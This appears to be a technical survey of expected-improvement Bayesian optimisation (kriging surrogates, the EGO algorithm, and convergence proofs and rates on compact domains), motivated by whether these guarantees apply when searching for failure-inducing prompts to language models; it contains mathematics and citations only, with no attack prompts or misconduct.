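# Expected-improvement search for failure inputs of expensive models, and whether its convergence guarantees hold for text prompts

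## The search problem and the expected-improvement method

Expected-improvement search looks for the highest value of a function when each evaluation takes a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, which is much faster to evaluate, to the results so far. It then evaluates the function at the input where the model predicts the largest average gain over the best value found. The method belongs to a family called Bayesian optimisation, which *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) traces to the 1960s. Engineers used such methods for design problems in which a single computer simulation could run for hours. After 2012, many machine-learning researchers adopted them to tune the settings of neural networks.

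A newer use is the search for failures in language models, AI systems that reply in text to a piece of text (the prompt). The function scores how badly the language model behaves on a prompt, and the tester looks for prompts with high scores. Proofs published between 2007 and 2011 show that, if the statistical model meets certain conditions, expected-improvement search finds the optimum of a continuous function on a compact domain (in practice, a closed and bounded region of ordinary space). A prompt is not a point in such a region, so it is not immediately clear which parts of the proofs still apply.

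### Costly queries to a black box

The failure score f(x) measures how badly the tested model behaves on input x, averaged over the model's randomness, if any. It might be the fraction of replies that contain a dangerous instruction, or a grader's mark between 0 and 1. A failure input is an input whose score reaches a threshold the tester chooses. A query is one run of the tested model on one input, plus the scoring of its output.

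The tester treats the model as a black box, feeding it inputs and observing only the outputs. White-box methods use information about a system's internals, in some cases to prove that it is safe. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives the usual reason for using black-box methods instead, which is that they generally scale to large, complex systems because they need no internal model. The drawback is that each query returns only a score, with no derivative to show the tester in which direction the score rises.

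The cost of a query varies enormously. A reply from a small chat model costs almost nothing, so a tester may do better with brute force than with any method described below. Testing agents, which are models that use tools to carry out long tasks, costs far more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, a little under $2 each, and that a single pass of a frontier model through GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, can cost $2,829. Human graders, where needed, add to the cost. Frazier puts the typical budget in Bayesian optimisation at a few hundred evaluations, which is the relevant scale here.

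### Three goals of failure search

People who search for failures have different goals. Some want the worst input, the x at which f is highest. This is global optimisation, and its natural measure of success is simple regret, the gap between the true maximum and the best score found. Others need only one input above the threshold, because one failure is enough to show that the system is unsafe. Others want many different failures, because they plan to repair the model and need to find everything that is wrong with it.

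Safety engineers call the search for any failure *falsification*. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from two other tasks. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failure with the highest probability p(x) of arising in use, and failure probability estimation computes how often failures arise overall. Both need a distribution over inputs. A search for the worst input doesn't need one, so the prompt it finds may be gibberish that no user would type. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) focuses on estimating the failure probability, on the grounds that doing this well also finds failures, including the most likely one.

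Expected improvement is a method for finding the worst input. It also works for falsification, though it is not the most natural method for that. If the maximum lies above the failure threshold, a search that approaches the maximum will cross the threshold, and the tester can stop there. Jones (2001), in *A Taxonomy of Global Optimization Methods Based on Response Surfaces*, treats the search for a known target value as a separate problem. His method assumes, for each untested point in turn, that the function reaches the target there, measures how plausible the existing data would be under that assumption, and queries the point where they would be most plausible.

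Expected improvement is poorly suited to collecting many different failures. Suppose an early query scores 0.95. A later prompt that scores 0.85 then counts as no improvement, even if it exposes an unrelated flaw. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems* likewise criticizes falsification methods in general because they tend to converge on one failure and leave the rest unexplored.

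*ProEval* (2026), which looks for failures in generative models, drops optimisation for this reason and tries to identify the whole set of inputs whose score exceeds the threshold. It criticises an earlier system, Bayesian Red Teaming, for still being essentially an optimiser and relying on a penalty for similar prompts to produce variety.

### Kriging: predicting scores nobody has measured

Suppose a tester has run n queries and wants to predict the score of an untested input. Linear regression would fit a formula to the scores and treat the remaining errors as independent noise. Jones, Schonlau and Welch (1998), in *Efficient Global Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, explain why this makes no sense for a deterministic computer program. Such a program always gives the same output for the same input, so the errors come entirely from the mismatch between the formula and the function.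 If the function is continuous, the errors at nearby inputs must be similar.

Kriging reduces the regression formula to a single constant and instead models how the deviations from that constant correlate. The name comes from mining geology, where the method is used to map the concentration of a mineral between drill holes from core samples. Statisticians call the same model a Gaussian process. It assumes that, before any query, the scores at any finite collection of inputs have a joint normal distribution with mean μ₀ and covariances given by a function k(x, x′). This function, called the kernel, sets how strongly the scores of two inputs are expected to correlate. The Gaussian process serves here as a surrogate model, an approximation of f that takes less computation to evaluate.

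Two kernels dominate the literature. Both start from a scaled distance r between the inputs, where r² is the sum over coordinates of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²/ℓᵢ². Each ℓᵢ is a length-scale: a small one means that the score can change a great deal over a short step in that coordinate. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ² exp(−r²/2)

and the Matérn kernel is

k(x, x′) = σ² · [2^(1−ν) / Γ(ν)] · (√(2ν) r)^ν · B_ν(√(2ν) r),

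where Γ is the gamma function and B_ν a modified Bessel function of the second kind. The formula looks worse than it is. At ν = ½ it reduces to σ² exp(−r), and as ν grows it approaches the Gaussian kernel. The parameter ν sets how smooth the modelled functions are: Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, notes that a function drawn from the model almost surely has continuous derivatives of every order below ν. The Gaussian kernel, with ν infinite, therefore amounts to a strong assumption that f is extremely smooth. Both kernels are also strictly positive definite on ordinary space, which means that no input's score follows with certainty from the scores at other inputs.

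Once the queries are in, Bayes' rule gives the prediction. Let y be the list of n observed scores, K the n × n table of kernel values between the tested inputs, c the list of kernel values between the new input x and each tested one, and **1** a list of n ones. The score at x then has a normal distribution with mean and variance

m(x) = μ₀ + cᵀK⁻¹(y − μ₀**1**)

s²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀK⁻¹c.

For example, suppose μ₀ = 0.10, σ = 0.40, and the only input tested so far scored 0.40. If an untested input's score has correlation ρ with that score, the formulas reduce to m = 0.10 + 0.30ρ and s = 0.40√(1 − ρ²). At ρ = 0.8, the prediction is 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24. At ρ = 0, the query gives no information about the untested input, so the prediction stays at 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40. At the tested input, the prediction is 0.40 and the standard deviation is zero. The formula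 for s² does not include the observed scores, so with a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends only on which inputs were tested.

In practice μ₀ is also unknown, so Jones and colleagues replace it with the estimate (**1**ᵀK⁻¹y)/(**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**) and add the term (1 − **1**ᵀK⁻¹c)²/(**1**ᵀK⁻¹**1**) to the variance to account for the error in that estimate. They also give a more intuitive way to derive the predicted mean. If we guess a score for the untested input and add it to the data as though we had observed it, the guess that makes the enlarged data set most likely under the model is the kriging prediction.

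### The expected-improvement formula

The surrogate gives every untested input a mean and a standard deviation, and the tester must choose which input to query next. Always querying the input with the highest mean can trap the search near a local optimum, while always querying the one with the highest standard deviation ignores what has been learned about where the scores are high. An acquisition function is a rule that rates untested inputs, and expected improvement is the most common one.

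Call the best score found so far the incumbent, b. If the next query, at x, returns f(x), the best score rises by f(x) − b when that is positive and by nothing otherwise. Expected improvement is the average of this gain under the surrogate's prediction:

EI(x) = E[max(f(x) − b, 0)].

To get a closed form, write f(x) = m + st, where t is a standard normal variable, and set z = (m − b)/s. The query beats the incumbent exactly when t > −z, so

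EI = ∫ (m − b + st) φ(t) dt, with t running from −z to infinity,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution. The integral splits in two. The constant part gives (m − b)Φ(z), because the normal curve is symmetric and the area to the right of −z equals the area to the left of z. The other part gives sφ(z), because tφ(t) is the derivative of −φ(t). Since m − b = sz, the sum is

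EI = s[φ(z) + zΦ(z)].

*On a New Improvement-Based Acquisition Function for Bayesian Optimization* (2018) gives the same derivation line by line for minimisation. When s = 0, the formula is undefined, and the expected improvement is max(m − b, 0).

Suppose the incumbent is 0.40 and the tester has two candidates. Candidate A is close to an input that scored about 0.35, and the surrogate gives it a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Candidate B is far from every tested input, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40. For A, z = −1, and EI = 0.05 × (0.242 − 0.159), or about 0.004. For B, z = −0.75, and EI = 0.40 × (0.301 − 0.170), or about 0.052. The tester queries B first, although its predicted score is far lower. B is somewhat more likely to beat the incumbent, at 23% against 16%, but most of the difference in EI comes from the margin. When B beats 0.40, it does so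 by 0.23 on average, compared with under 0.03 for A.

Expected improvement rises with the mean, at rate Φ(z), and with the standard deviation, at rate φ(z). Both rates are positive everywhere, so the formula balances promising regions against unexplored ones with no extra setting to tune. Jones and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable and five tested points, where the surrogate's best point is near x = 2.8, which is only a local optimum. The first query is made there and removes most of the uncertainty nearby, and the next is at x = 8.8, on the far side of the domain.

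The rule considers only the result of the next query. Bull describes it as the strategy that would be optimal if the search were always about to end after that query. A tester with two hundred queries left might gain by using one purely to gather information, but expected improvement doesn't account for that benefit. Frazier notes that an optimal multi-step rule exists in principle but is extremely hard to compute.

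### The EGO algorithm

Efficient global optimisation (EGO), introduced in the 1998 paper by Jones and colleagues, made the method popular. It added a way to check the surrogate before relying on it and a way to maximise expected improvement exactly. Jonas Mockus usually gets the credit for the criterion itself. Jones and colleagues cite a 1978 chapter by Mockus and two co-authors, while Bull cites a 1974 paper by Mockus and adds that the computers of the time were too weak to run the technique in full. V. R. Šaltenis had published an explicit formula earlier, in 1971.

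EGO begins with an initial design, a set of queries spread evenly over the domain. The design is a Latin hypercube, in which every coordinate takes evenly spaced values across its range, and the EGO paper recommends about ten points per dimension. EGO then fits the kernel by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed scores most probable. The kernel has one activity parameter and one smoothness exponent for each coordinate, though the paper's tests fix the exponents at 2, which gives the Gaussian kernel.

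The next step is to validate the surrogate by leaving out each observation in turn, predicting it from the others, and counting how many standard deviations the prediction misses by. If the surrogate is sound, nearly all the misses should lie between −3 and +3. On the Goldstein–Price function, a standard test problem, one miss was around 4 and the others showed a systematic bias. Taking logarithms of the function values fixed both problems. The predictions were still not very accurate, but the standard deviations now reflected how inaccurate they were, and expected improvement depends on that. If neither a logarithm nor an inverse transformation gives a satisfactory fit, the paper recommends against continuing with the method.

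EGO then chooses the next query by finding the input with the highest expected improvement. It uses branch and bound, which divides the domain into boxes and discards those that cannot contain the maximum. Because expected improvement increases in both m and s, an upper bound on each over a box gives an upper bound on expected improvement there. If the highest expected improvement is below 1% of the current best function value, the search stops. Otherwise EGO runs the query, refits the surrogate and repeats the process. Choosing one query took up to a few minutes on a 1998 desktop computer, which is short compared with a twenty-hour crash simulation.

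| Test function | Dimensions | Initial queries | Total queries at stopping | Actual error at stopping | Queries needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 2 | 21 | 28 | 0.2% | 28 |
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 21 | 32 | 0.1% | 32 |
| Hartman 3 | 3 | 33 | 34 | 1.7% | 35 |
| Hartman 6 | 6 | 65 | 84 | 1.9% | 121 |

These are very few queries for functions with several local optima, but the four functions are smooth and have at most six variables. Full branch and bound was already too slow on the six-variable function, so the search kept only the 50 best boxes at a time and no longer guaranteed an exact maximum.

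The stopping rule fired too early on both Hartman functions, and on Hartman 6 the search needed 37 more queries to reach the accuracy that the rule had implied. Jones and colleagues give two reasons. The standard deviation ignores the error in the fitted kernel parameters, so it tends to be too small. The rule also measures only the gain from one more query, while the tester cares about the gain from all the queries that could still follow. Requiring the rule to hold twice in a row reduced the errors to 0.5% and 0.6%, but it does not settle how much a stopped search proves.

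The likelihood fit can fail more badly than that. Jones gives the example of a sine wave that the initial design happens to sample only at its crests. Every score is the same, so the fitted variance is zero and expected improvement is zero everywhere. This is very unlikely with a sine wave, but it can easily happen when testing a well-trained model, because the first fifty prompts may all produce perfect behaviour and score 0.

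EGO also assumes that a repeated query returns the same score, and the EGO paper leaves noisy functions to later work. The paper proves no convergence theorem, but it conjectures that if the search region is a box, the objective is continuous, and the activity parameters are bounded away from zero, the queries will eventually come arbitrarily close to every point in the box.

### Prompts as inputs

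A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each position in a prompt can hold any of the V tokens in the vocabulary, so there are V^L possible prompts of L tokens. Prompt space is the set of all token strings up to a given length.

Some of the features Frazier lists as typical of Bayesian optimisation also apply to prompt search: the function is a black box, queries are expensive, and there are no derivatives. But Frazier also describes the inputs as vectors of real numbers, usually with no more than about 20 coordinates. Prompt space differs from such a domain in two ways.

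Text prompts have no natural distance between them. In a crash simulation, steel 2.0 mm thick is clearly close to steel 2.1 mm thick, but token 4,012 has no more in common with token 4,013 than with any other token. Counting the positions at which two prompts differ gives a doubtful distance, since inserting "not" into a request barely changes the string but may reverse what it asks for, while two paraphrases can share hardly a word. The tester therefore has to choose a measure of similarity, and that choice assumes, perhaps wrongly, which prompts fail together. *BOSS* (2020), which applies expected improvement to strings, uses a kernel that counts the sub-sequences of characters two strings share, gaps allowed, and divides by √(k(a, a) k(b, b)) so that long strings do not look similar just because of their length.

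Prompt space is also finite but enormous. Finiteness simplifies some of the theory, but it makes expected improvement harder to maximize, because there are no intermediate points between two prompts, no boxes to bound as EGO does, and no gradient to follow. The formula s[φ(z) + zΦ(z)] still applies, since it needs only a mean and a standard deviation, and a kernel on strings supplies both. Evaluating it for one prompt takes little computation, but evaluating it for all V^L prompts to find the maximum is infeasible at any realistic length.

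## Proofs of convergence on a compact continuous domain

The convergence proofs apply to points with d real coordinates, such as the thicknesses of d steel panels, in a compact region. Engineers designed the method for this kind of input. Compactness matters mainly because every infinite sequence of points in such a region has a subsequence that converges to a point of the region. A continuous score on a compact region also has a maximum, so simple regret is well defined. A search converges on f if its simple regret tends to zero as the number of queries grows without limit.

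### Why the queries must be dense

A sequence of queries is dense if it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the domain. An algorithm converges on every continuous function if and only if its queries are dense for every continuous function. This criterion comes from a 1989 book by Törn and Žilinskas, and *Examples of inconsistency in optimization by expected improvement* (Yarotsky, 2012) sketches the short proof.

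If the queries are dense, some of them come arbitrarily close to the maximiser, and by continuity their scores come arbitrarily close to the maximum. Conversely, suppose that on some continuous f the queries never enter a certain small ball. We can construct a new continuous function by changing f only inside that ball, adding a spike that rises above every score outside it. The algorithm chooses each query from the scores it has already observed, and these are the same for both functions, so it makes the same queries on the new function and misses the maximum however long it runs.

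The criterion applies to a guarantee over the whole class of functions, so a search can still succeed on one particular function without dense queries, for instance if its first query lands on the maximum. In failure search, the spike is a failure confined to a tiny region, and no method is guaranteed to find every such failure without eventually testing close to every input. A tester who knows more about f, such as a limit on how steeply the score can rise, may be able to skip some regions.

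A tester can produce dense queries simply by refining a grid repeatedly. Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, therefore concede that a convergence proof gives little reason to prefer expected improvement to such a grid. Because expected improvement looks only one query ahead, it might keep querying one good region and never search the rest of the domain. They see the proof's main practical interest in ruling this out.

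### The setting of Vazquez and Bect's theorem

Locatelli ruled this out in 1997 for functions of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1, with Brownian motion as the surrogate. Mockus claimed a much more general result in 1989, but his proof has a gap in the lemma that asserts density. *Convergence properties of the expected improvement algorithm* (Vazquez and Bect, 2007) gives the first general proof.

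The proofs assume a compact domain in d-dimensional space and a Gaussian process with mean μ₀ = 0 and a continuous, positive definite kernel k. The tester knows the kernel and keeps it fixed, but may estimate its parameters from a first batch of queries if they don't change afterwards. Each query returns f(x) exactly, without noise. The first query can be anywhere in the domain, and each later one maximizes expected improvement over the whole domain, with ties broken in any way.

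Vazquez and Bect's proof uses few properties of the formula s[φ(z) + zΦ(z)]. It requires an input's rating to be a continuous function of its predicted margin over the incumbent, m − b, and its variance, s². The rating must also be zero when the variance is zero and the margin is not positive, and positive whenever the variance is positive. Any rule with these properties converges under the same conditions. The probability of beating the incumbent does not meet these requirements because it is not continuous. For an input whose mean equals the incumbent, the probability is one half for every positive variance and jumps when the variance reaches zero.

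### Functions the kernel can represent

The first version of the theorem covers functions in the kernel's reproducing-kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space consists of all finite sums Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, ·) and their limits of finite norm. Each term in a sum is a copy of the kernel placed at a point xᵢ and multiplied by a weight aᵢ, and the squared norm of the sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). With μ₀ = 0, the predicted mean mₙ after n queries is one of these finite sums.

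The norm ‖f‖ measures how rough f is relative to the kernel. A function that wiggles more than the kernel does needs large weights of opposite sign, so its norm is large. Bull shows that for a Matérn kernel on a box, the RKHS contains the same functions as the Sobolev space of order ν + d/2. Roughly, these are the functions whose derivatives up to that order have finite mean square.

One inequality does most of the work in both Vazquez and Bect's proof and Bull's. For every f in the RKHS, every x and every set of queries,

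|f(x) − mₙ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ sₙ(x).

The surrogate's standard deviation sₙ(x) is derived by treating f as random, but it also gives a worst-case bound for a fixed f. The prediction error at x is at most ‖f‖ sₙ(x), so if ‖f‖ = 3 and sₙ(x) = 0.05, the prediction is wrong by at most 0.15. In the RKHS, the predicted mean is the perpendicular projection of f onto the space spanned by the kernel copies at the tested points, and sₙ(x) is the distance from the kernel copy at x to that space. The bound then follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

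### The no-empty-ball property

The theorem also requires the kernel to have what Vazquez and Bect call the no-empty-ball property. For every sequence of tested points and every point y in the domain, the surrogate's variance at y must tend to zero if and only if the tested points come arbitrarily close to y. So if the variance at y tends to zero, every ball around y contains a tested point.

Half of this holds for any continuous kernel. Predicting f(y) from all the queries is at least as accurate as copying the score of the nearest tested point xᵢ, so

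sₙ²(y) ≤ k(y, y) + k(xᵢ, xᵢ) − 2k(xᵢ, y),

and the right side tends to zero as xᵢ approaches y. The other half can fail. Some kernels describe functions so smooth that scores from one small region determine the function everywhere, much as a power series around one point does, and the surrogate then becomes certain about places where nobody has tested. The Gaussian kernel is of this kind, and expected improvement with such a kernel can miss the maximum of some smooth functions.

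Vazquez and Bect give a sufficient condition using the kernel's spectral density S(u), which describes how strongly each frequency u appears in functions drawn from the model. The kernel must depend only on the difference between two inputs, and 1/S(u) must grow no faster than a power of |u|. Every Matérn kernel satisfies this condition because its spectral density falls like |u|^(−2ν−d). The kernel σ² exp(−α‖x − x′‖^p) also satisfies it for any p strictly between 0 and 2. At p = 2 it is the Gaussian kernel, whose spectral density falls too fast to meet the condition.

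The condition works because, with enough weight on high frequencies, the RKHS contains smooth bumps that are zero outside any ball we choose, however small. The lower bound on rates uses the same construction. Suppose no query ever lands in some ball around y, and let g be a bump inside that ball. All n queries of g would return zero, so the surrogate would predict zero at y, with error g(y). By the inequality above, sₙ(y) ≥ g(y)/‖g‖. The right side does not depend on n, so the standard deviation at y can never fall below it. This holds even if the tester is searching a function other than g, since the variance depends only on where the queries are.

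### The proof for functions in the RKHS

Under these conditions, expected improvement queries a dense set of points in the domain for every f in the RKHS and every starting point. The proof is by contradiction and has three steps.

The first step shows that the maximum expected improvement over the domain tends to zero along a subsequence of queries. Because the domain is compact, some subsequence of the queries converges to a point y*. Later queries in this subsequence lie closer and closer to earlier ones, so the surrogate's standard deviation at each query, computed just before the query is made, tends to zero. By the error inequality, its predicted mean there tends to f(y*). The incumbent is at least as high as the score of the previous query in the subsequence, and those scores also tend to f(y*). In the limit, the chosen input has no variance and no positive margin over the incumbent,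 so its expected improvement tends to zero. Since the search always picks the input with the highest expected improvement, the maximum over the domain tends to zero along the same subsequence.

Now suppose that the queries are not dense, so that some ball around a point y contains no queries. By the no-empty-ball property, the standard deviation at y stays above a positive constant. The predicted mean at y is bounded below, because it differs from f(y) by at most ‖f‖√k(y, y), and the incumbent is at most the true maximum. The predicted mean can therefore fall below the incumbent by only a bounded amount, so the expected improvement at y also stays above a positive constant.

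The third step combines these results to reach a contradiction. The largest expected improvement in the domain is at least the expected improvement at y, which stays above its positive lower bound, but the largest expected improvement also comes arbitrarily close to zero. Therefore, no such y exists.

The lower bound on expected improvement at y can be very small. Suppose the standard deviation at y never falls below 0.2, the predicted mean there never falls below 0.10, and the incumbent never rises above 0.90. Then z is at least −4, and the expected improvement at y is at least 0.2 × 0.0000071, or about 0.0000014. The search will eventually enter the neighbourhood, but it may first make a great many queries at points where the expected improvement is only a millionth or two.

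### Functions drawn from the prior

A Bayesian would object to choosing the RKHS as the function class, because the surrogate treats f as a random draw from a Gaussian process, and by Driscoll's theorem such a draw almost never lies in the RKHS. Vazquez and Bect note that the prior probability of the RKHS is zero under their assumptions. With a Matérn kernel, a typical draw has derivatives only of orders below ν, while members of the RKHS have smoothness ν + d/2. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) adds that the RKHS may shrink further as the kernel becomes smoother.

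Vazquez and Bect therefore prove a second version, in which the same kernel conditions make the queries dense for almost every function drawn from the prior. The proof has the same outline, but ‖f‖ is now infinite, so the error inequality gives no useful bound. They instead use the fact that, if f comes from the prior, the average squared prediction error at the next query equals the variance there.

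The proof uses a sequence of moments at which the next query will land close to an earlier one, first within a distance r₁, then within a smaller distance r₂, and so on. Compactness ensures that every such moment arrives. The distances are small enough that the variance at the j-th moment is at most 1/j². By Markov's inequality, the chance that the squared error exceeds a given ε is then at most 1/(εj²). These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many of the squared errors exceed ε, and the errors tend to zero. This replaces the first step of the earlier proof. The second step uses the fact that the predicted mean at a fixed point is a martingale, a random sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value, and that its average square is bounded. Such a sequence converges with probability one, so the prediction still converges at an unvisited point.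 Applying the argument to a countable dense set of points finishes the proof.

Neither version implies the other. Almost every function drawn from the prior lies outside the RKHS, so the RKHS version does not cover it. The almost-sure version can fail on a set of functions with prior probability zero, and that set could include the entire RKHS.

A well-trained model's failure score may be exactly 0 over large parts of the domain. Bull notes that a reasonable objective can be constant on an interval, but such functions have probability zero under the usual priors. The almost-sure version therefore gives no assurance about such a function, while the RKHS version does if the score rises smoothly enough where failures begin. The tester can't check that smoothness from the data because, as Bull observes, f can appear to have an arbitrarily small norm and still have a spike where no one has tested.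 If the score jumps at the edge of a failure region, it isn't continuous, and neither version applies.

### What the theorem left open

Vazquez and Bect ended by asking whether the algorithm converges for all continuous functions, as Mockus had claimed, and whether the no-empty-ball condition can be relaxed.

Bect and colleagues answered the second question for functions drawn from the prior. They measure what remains to be learned by the surrogate's estimate of the simple regret, which is the expected value of max f − b given the data, where b is the incumbent. A query at x raises the incumbent on average by its expected improvement, EI(x), and doesn't change the true maximum, so this estimate falls on average by exactly EI(x). The estimate starts finite and can't go below zero, so the expected improvements of the chosen queries must have a finite expected sum, and the largest expected improvement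 in the domain tends to zero with probability one. In the limit, no input has any expected improvement, which is possible only if the surrogate is certain of every score and none exceeds the incumbent.

That argument's only condition on the kernel is that draws are continuous, so it covers the Gaussian kernel. It works on any compact metric space, meaning any compact set with a distance between its points. However, it does not show that the queries become dense in the domain. With a very smooth kernel, the surrogate's uncertainty about a region can vanish without any queries there, which is justified if f comes from the prior.

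For functions in the RKHS, the rates in the next part also hold for the Gaussian kernel, so the search still converges to the maximum even if its queries leave gaps in the domain. Yarotsky reports that Vazquez and Bect conjectured convergence for all continuous functions when the kernel has the no-empty-ball property, and that Locatelli's result confirms this for Brownian motion. Without that property, convergence does not hold for all continuous functions.

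### How fast the regret can fall

Convergence in the limit can be arbitrarily slow. Bull's 2011 paper gives convergence rates that depend on the dimension d (the number of coordinates the tester can vary) and the kernel's smoothness ν (roughly the number of derivatives of a function drawn from the surrogate). Bull considers all functions whose RKHS norm is at most some R and judges a search method by its worst expected simple regret over this set. The method does not take R as an input. The domain must be compact and have a non-empty interior.

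The best rate that any method can achieve by this standard, the minimax rate, is n^(−ν/d) after n queries. The lower bound comes from the bumps described above. We divide the domain into 2n equal cells, each of width proportional to n^(−1/d), and define for each cell a function that is a smooth bump inside it and zero elsewhere. Halving a bump's width while keeping its height fixed multiplies its norm by about 2^ν. To keep the norm below R, the height must shrink by the same factor, so the bumps have height proportional to n^(−ν/d).

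Suppose all n queries have returned zero. The tester has visited at most n of the 2n cells, so the data fit a function that is zero everywhere and one with a bump in any unvisited cell equally well. Even if the method chooses its queries at random, at least one cell has a probability of at least 1/2 of staying unvisited. If the bump is in that cell, the expected regret is at least half the bump's height. The argument doesn't depend on expected improvement or Gaussian processes, so it applies to any algorithm that knows nothing more about f.

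A very simple method reaches the same rate. It spreads n points evenly over the domain, queries them all, fits a smooth interpolant to the scores, and reports the point where the interpolant is highest. Every input lies within a distance of about n^(−1/d) of a tested one, and standard results bound the interpolation error by a multiple of that distance to the power ν. The score at the reported point falls short of the true maximum by at most twice the largest error, because the interpolant can be too low at the true maximum and too high at the reported point. The method chooses its test points without using the scores. Bull calls it clearly poor on average, and any good adaptive method should beat it in practice. Its worst-case rate is still optimal, so such a rate does not show that a method performs well on average.

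### The guaranteed rate for expected improvement

For expected improvement with a fixed kernel, Bull proves that the worst-case regret falls at least as fast as n^(−min(ν,1)/d), up to a power of log n when ν ≤ 1. This is nearly the minimax rate for rough functions (ν ≤ 1), but for smoother functions (ν > 1) the guaranteed rate stays at n^(−1/d) however large ν is.

The proof makes the first step of Vazquez and Bect's argument quantitative by counting the queries with a large standard deviation. It covers the domain with q balls of radius about q^(−1/d). The kernel bounds how much two scores in the same ball can differ. So if a ball already contains a query, the standard deviation at the next query in it, just before evaluation, is at most a constant times q^(−min(ν,1)/d), ignoring logarithms. Only the first query in each ball can exceed this bound, so at most q queries do.

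The second count is of queries that raise the incumbent by a large amount. Let B be a bound on the norm of f under the kernel k, so that no score exceeds Bσ in absolute value. The incumbent can then rise by at most 2Bσ in total, so at most q queries can raise it by more than 2Bσ/q. Together, the two counts imply that at least one query between the q-th and the 3q-th has both a small standard deviation and a small gain.

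At that query, the expected improvement of the chosen input is at most the gain plus (B + 1)s. The true maximiser had an expected improvement of at least τ(−B)/τ(B) times the current regret, where τ(z) = φ(z) + zΦ(z). The search preferred the chosen input to the maximiser, so

regret ≤ [τ(B)/τ(−B)] × [2Bσ/q + (B + 1)s].

Substituting the bound on s gives the rate. The constant in front is 13 when B = 1 and about 7,900 when B = 3, so the guarantee weakens very quickly if the function is rougher than the kernel allows for. If the tester re-estimates σ by maximum likelihood after each query, B can grow without limit as σ shrinks, and the search may then never converge.

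The rate stops improving at ν = 1 because the proof bounds the standard deviation by the distance to a single earlier query. When f is smooth and many queries surround a point, the surrogate predicts f there much more accurately than this bound implies. But the standard results showing this require queries spread fairly evenly through the region, and Bull could not tell whether expected improvement spreads them that way. The algorithm may therefore converge faster than the proof shows.

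### Adding random queries

Bull's remedy is to choose a fixed share ε of the queries uniformly at random and the rest by expected improvement. For every finite ν, the worst-case regret then falls at the minimax rate n^(−ν/d), up to logarithmic factors. The result holds even if the tester re-estimates the kernel's parameters within fixed bounds.

Random queries leave only small gaps. If the domain is divided into m cells, a few multiples of m log m random queries will almost certainly hit all of them, so after n queries every input lies within about (n/log n)^(−1/d) of a tested one. The standard deviation is then small everywhere, and by the error inequality the surrogate approximates the whole function to the required accuracy. The next query that expected improvement chooses must therefore score close to the maximum.

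In this proof, the random queries provide all the exploration, and expected improvement has to choose only one query in the second half of the run. Some inference is still needed because, as Bull notes, purely random search does not in general reach the rate. For ε, he mentions 0.1 and 0.01, values from a reinforcement learning textbook, and recommends calibrating it to the problem. *Enhancing Gaussian Process Surrogates for Optimization and Posterior Approximation via Random Exploration* (2024) adds random exploration to search rules related to expected improvement and nearly attains the same rate.

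According to *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), Vázquez and Petit proved in July 2026 that plain expected improvement with a fixed Matérn kernel reaches the rate n^(−ν/d) without any random queries. Their proof replaces Bull's covering by balls with a different geometric fact. In the version that Wang and Zheng use, among any q queries, however they were chosen, at least one had a standard deviation of at most a constant times q^(−ν/d) just before it was run.

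The standard deviation at a new query is the distance from the kernel function centred there to the space spanned by the kernel functions centred at the earlier queries. For a Matérn kernel, a q-dimensional space can come within about q^(−ν/d) of every kernel function centred in the domain. Therefore only a limited number of queries can have a large standard deviation when they are made, even if the queries are unevenly spread.

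Substituting this bound on s into Bull's inequality gives the rate n^(−ν/d) when ν ≤ d, because the other term, 2Bσ/q, is then no larger. When ν > d, repeating the argument reduces that term. The gains after the q-th query add up to at most the regret remaining at that point. If that regret is of order q^(−1), some later query before the 3q-th has a gain of order q^(−2) and a small standard deviation, so the regret falls to order q^(−2) or q^(−ν/d), whichever is larger. A few repetitions give the full rate.

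Other methods match or nearly match this rate. *Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (2025) proves nearly the same rate for a rule that queries the input with the highest plausible score, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. Wang and Zheng prove it, up to a factor of √(log n), for Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the surrogate and queries its highest point. An evenly spread grid with an interpolant also achieves it, so the worst-case rate gives no reason to choose one of these methods over another.

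### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Convergence still holds if the search maximises expected improvement only to within a constant factor. *HapBO* (2026) multiplies expected improvement by a weight that expresses an expert's opinion, given in ordinary language, of where good inputs lie. It shows that if the weight is continuous, stays fixed during the run and always lies between some m > 0 and 1, Bull's bound grows by a factor of at most 1/m. By the same reasoning, if the search always finds an input with at least half of the highest available expected improvement, the bound doubles and the rate is unchanged. Vazquez and Bect's proof also holds in this case, since the largest expected improvement is at most twice that of the chosen input and still comes arbitrarily close to zero.

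With that allowance, the proofs rest on the following assumptions.

1. The inputs form a compact subset of d-dimensional space. The proofs need this to make the queries pile up, and Bull's rates also need the region to have an interior.
2. The failure score is continuous, and either it lies in the kernel's RKHS or it is a typical draw from the prior.
3. The kernel is continuous, and the tester fixes it, with all its parameters, before the main search begins. Bull's version with random queries is an exception and allows refitting.
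4. The kernel is rough enough to have the no-empty-ball property. Density requires this. Convergence to the maximum does not, so long as the second assumption holds.
5. Each query returns the exact value of f(x), without noise.
6. The search finds an input whose expected improvement is the highest in the whole domain, or at least a fixed fraction of the highest.
7. The tester can go on making queries without limit.

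## Counterexamples and noise: when expected improvement need not converge

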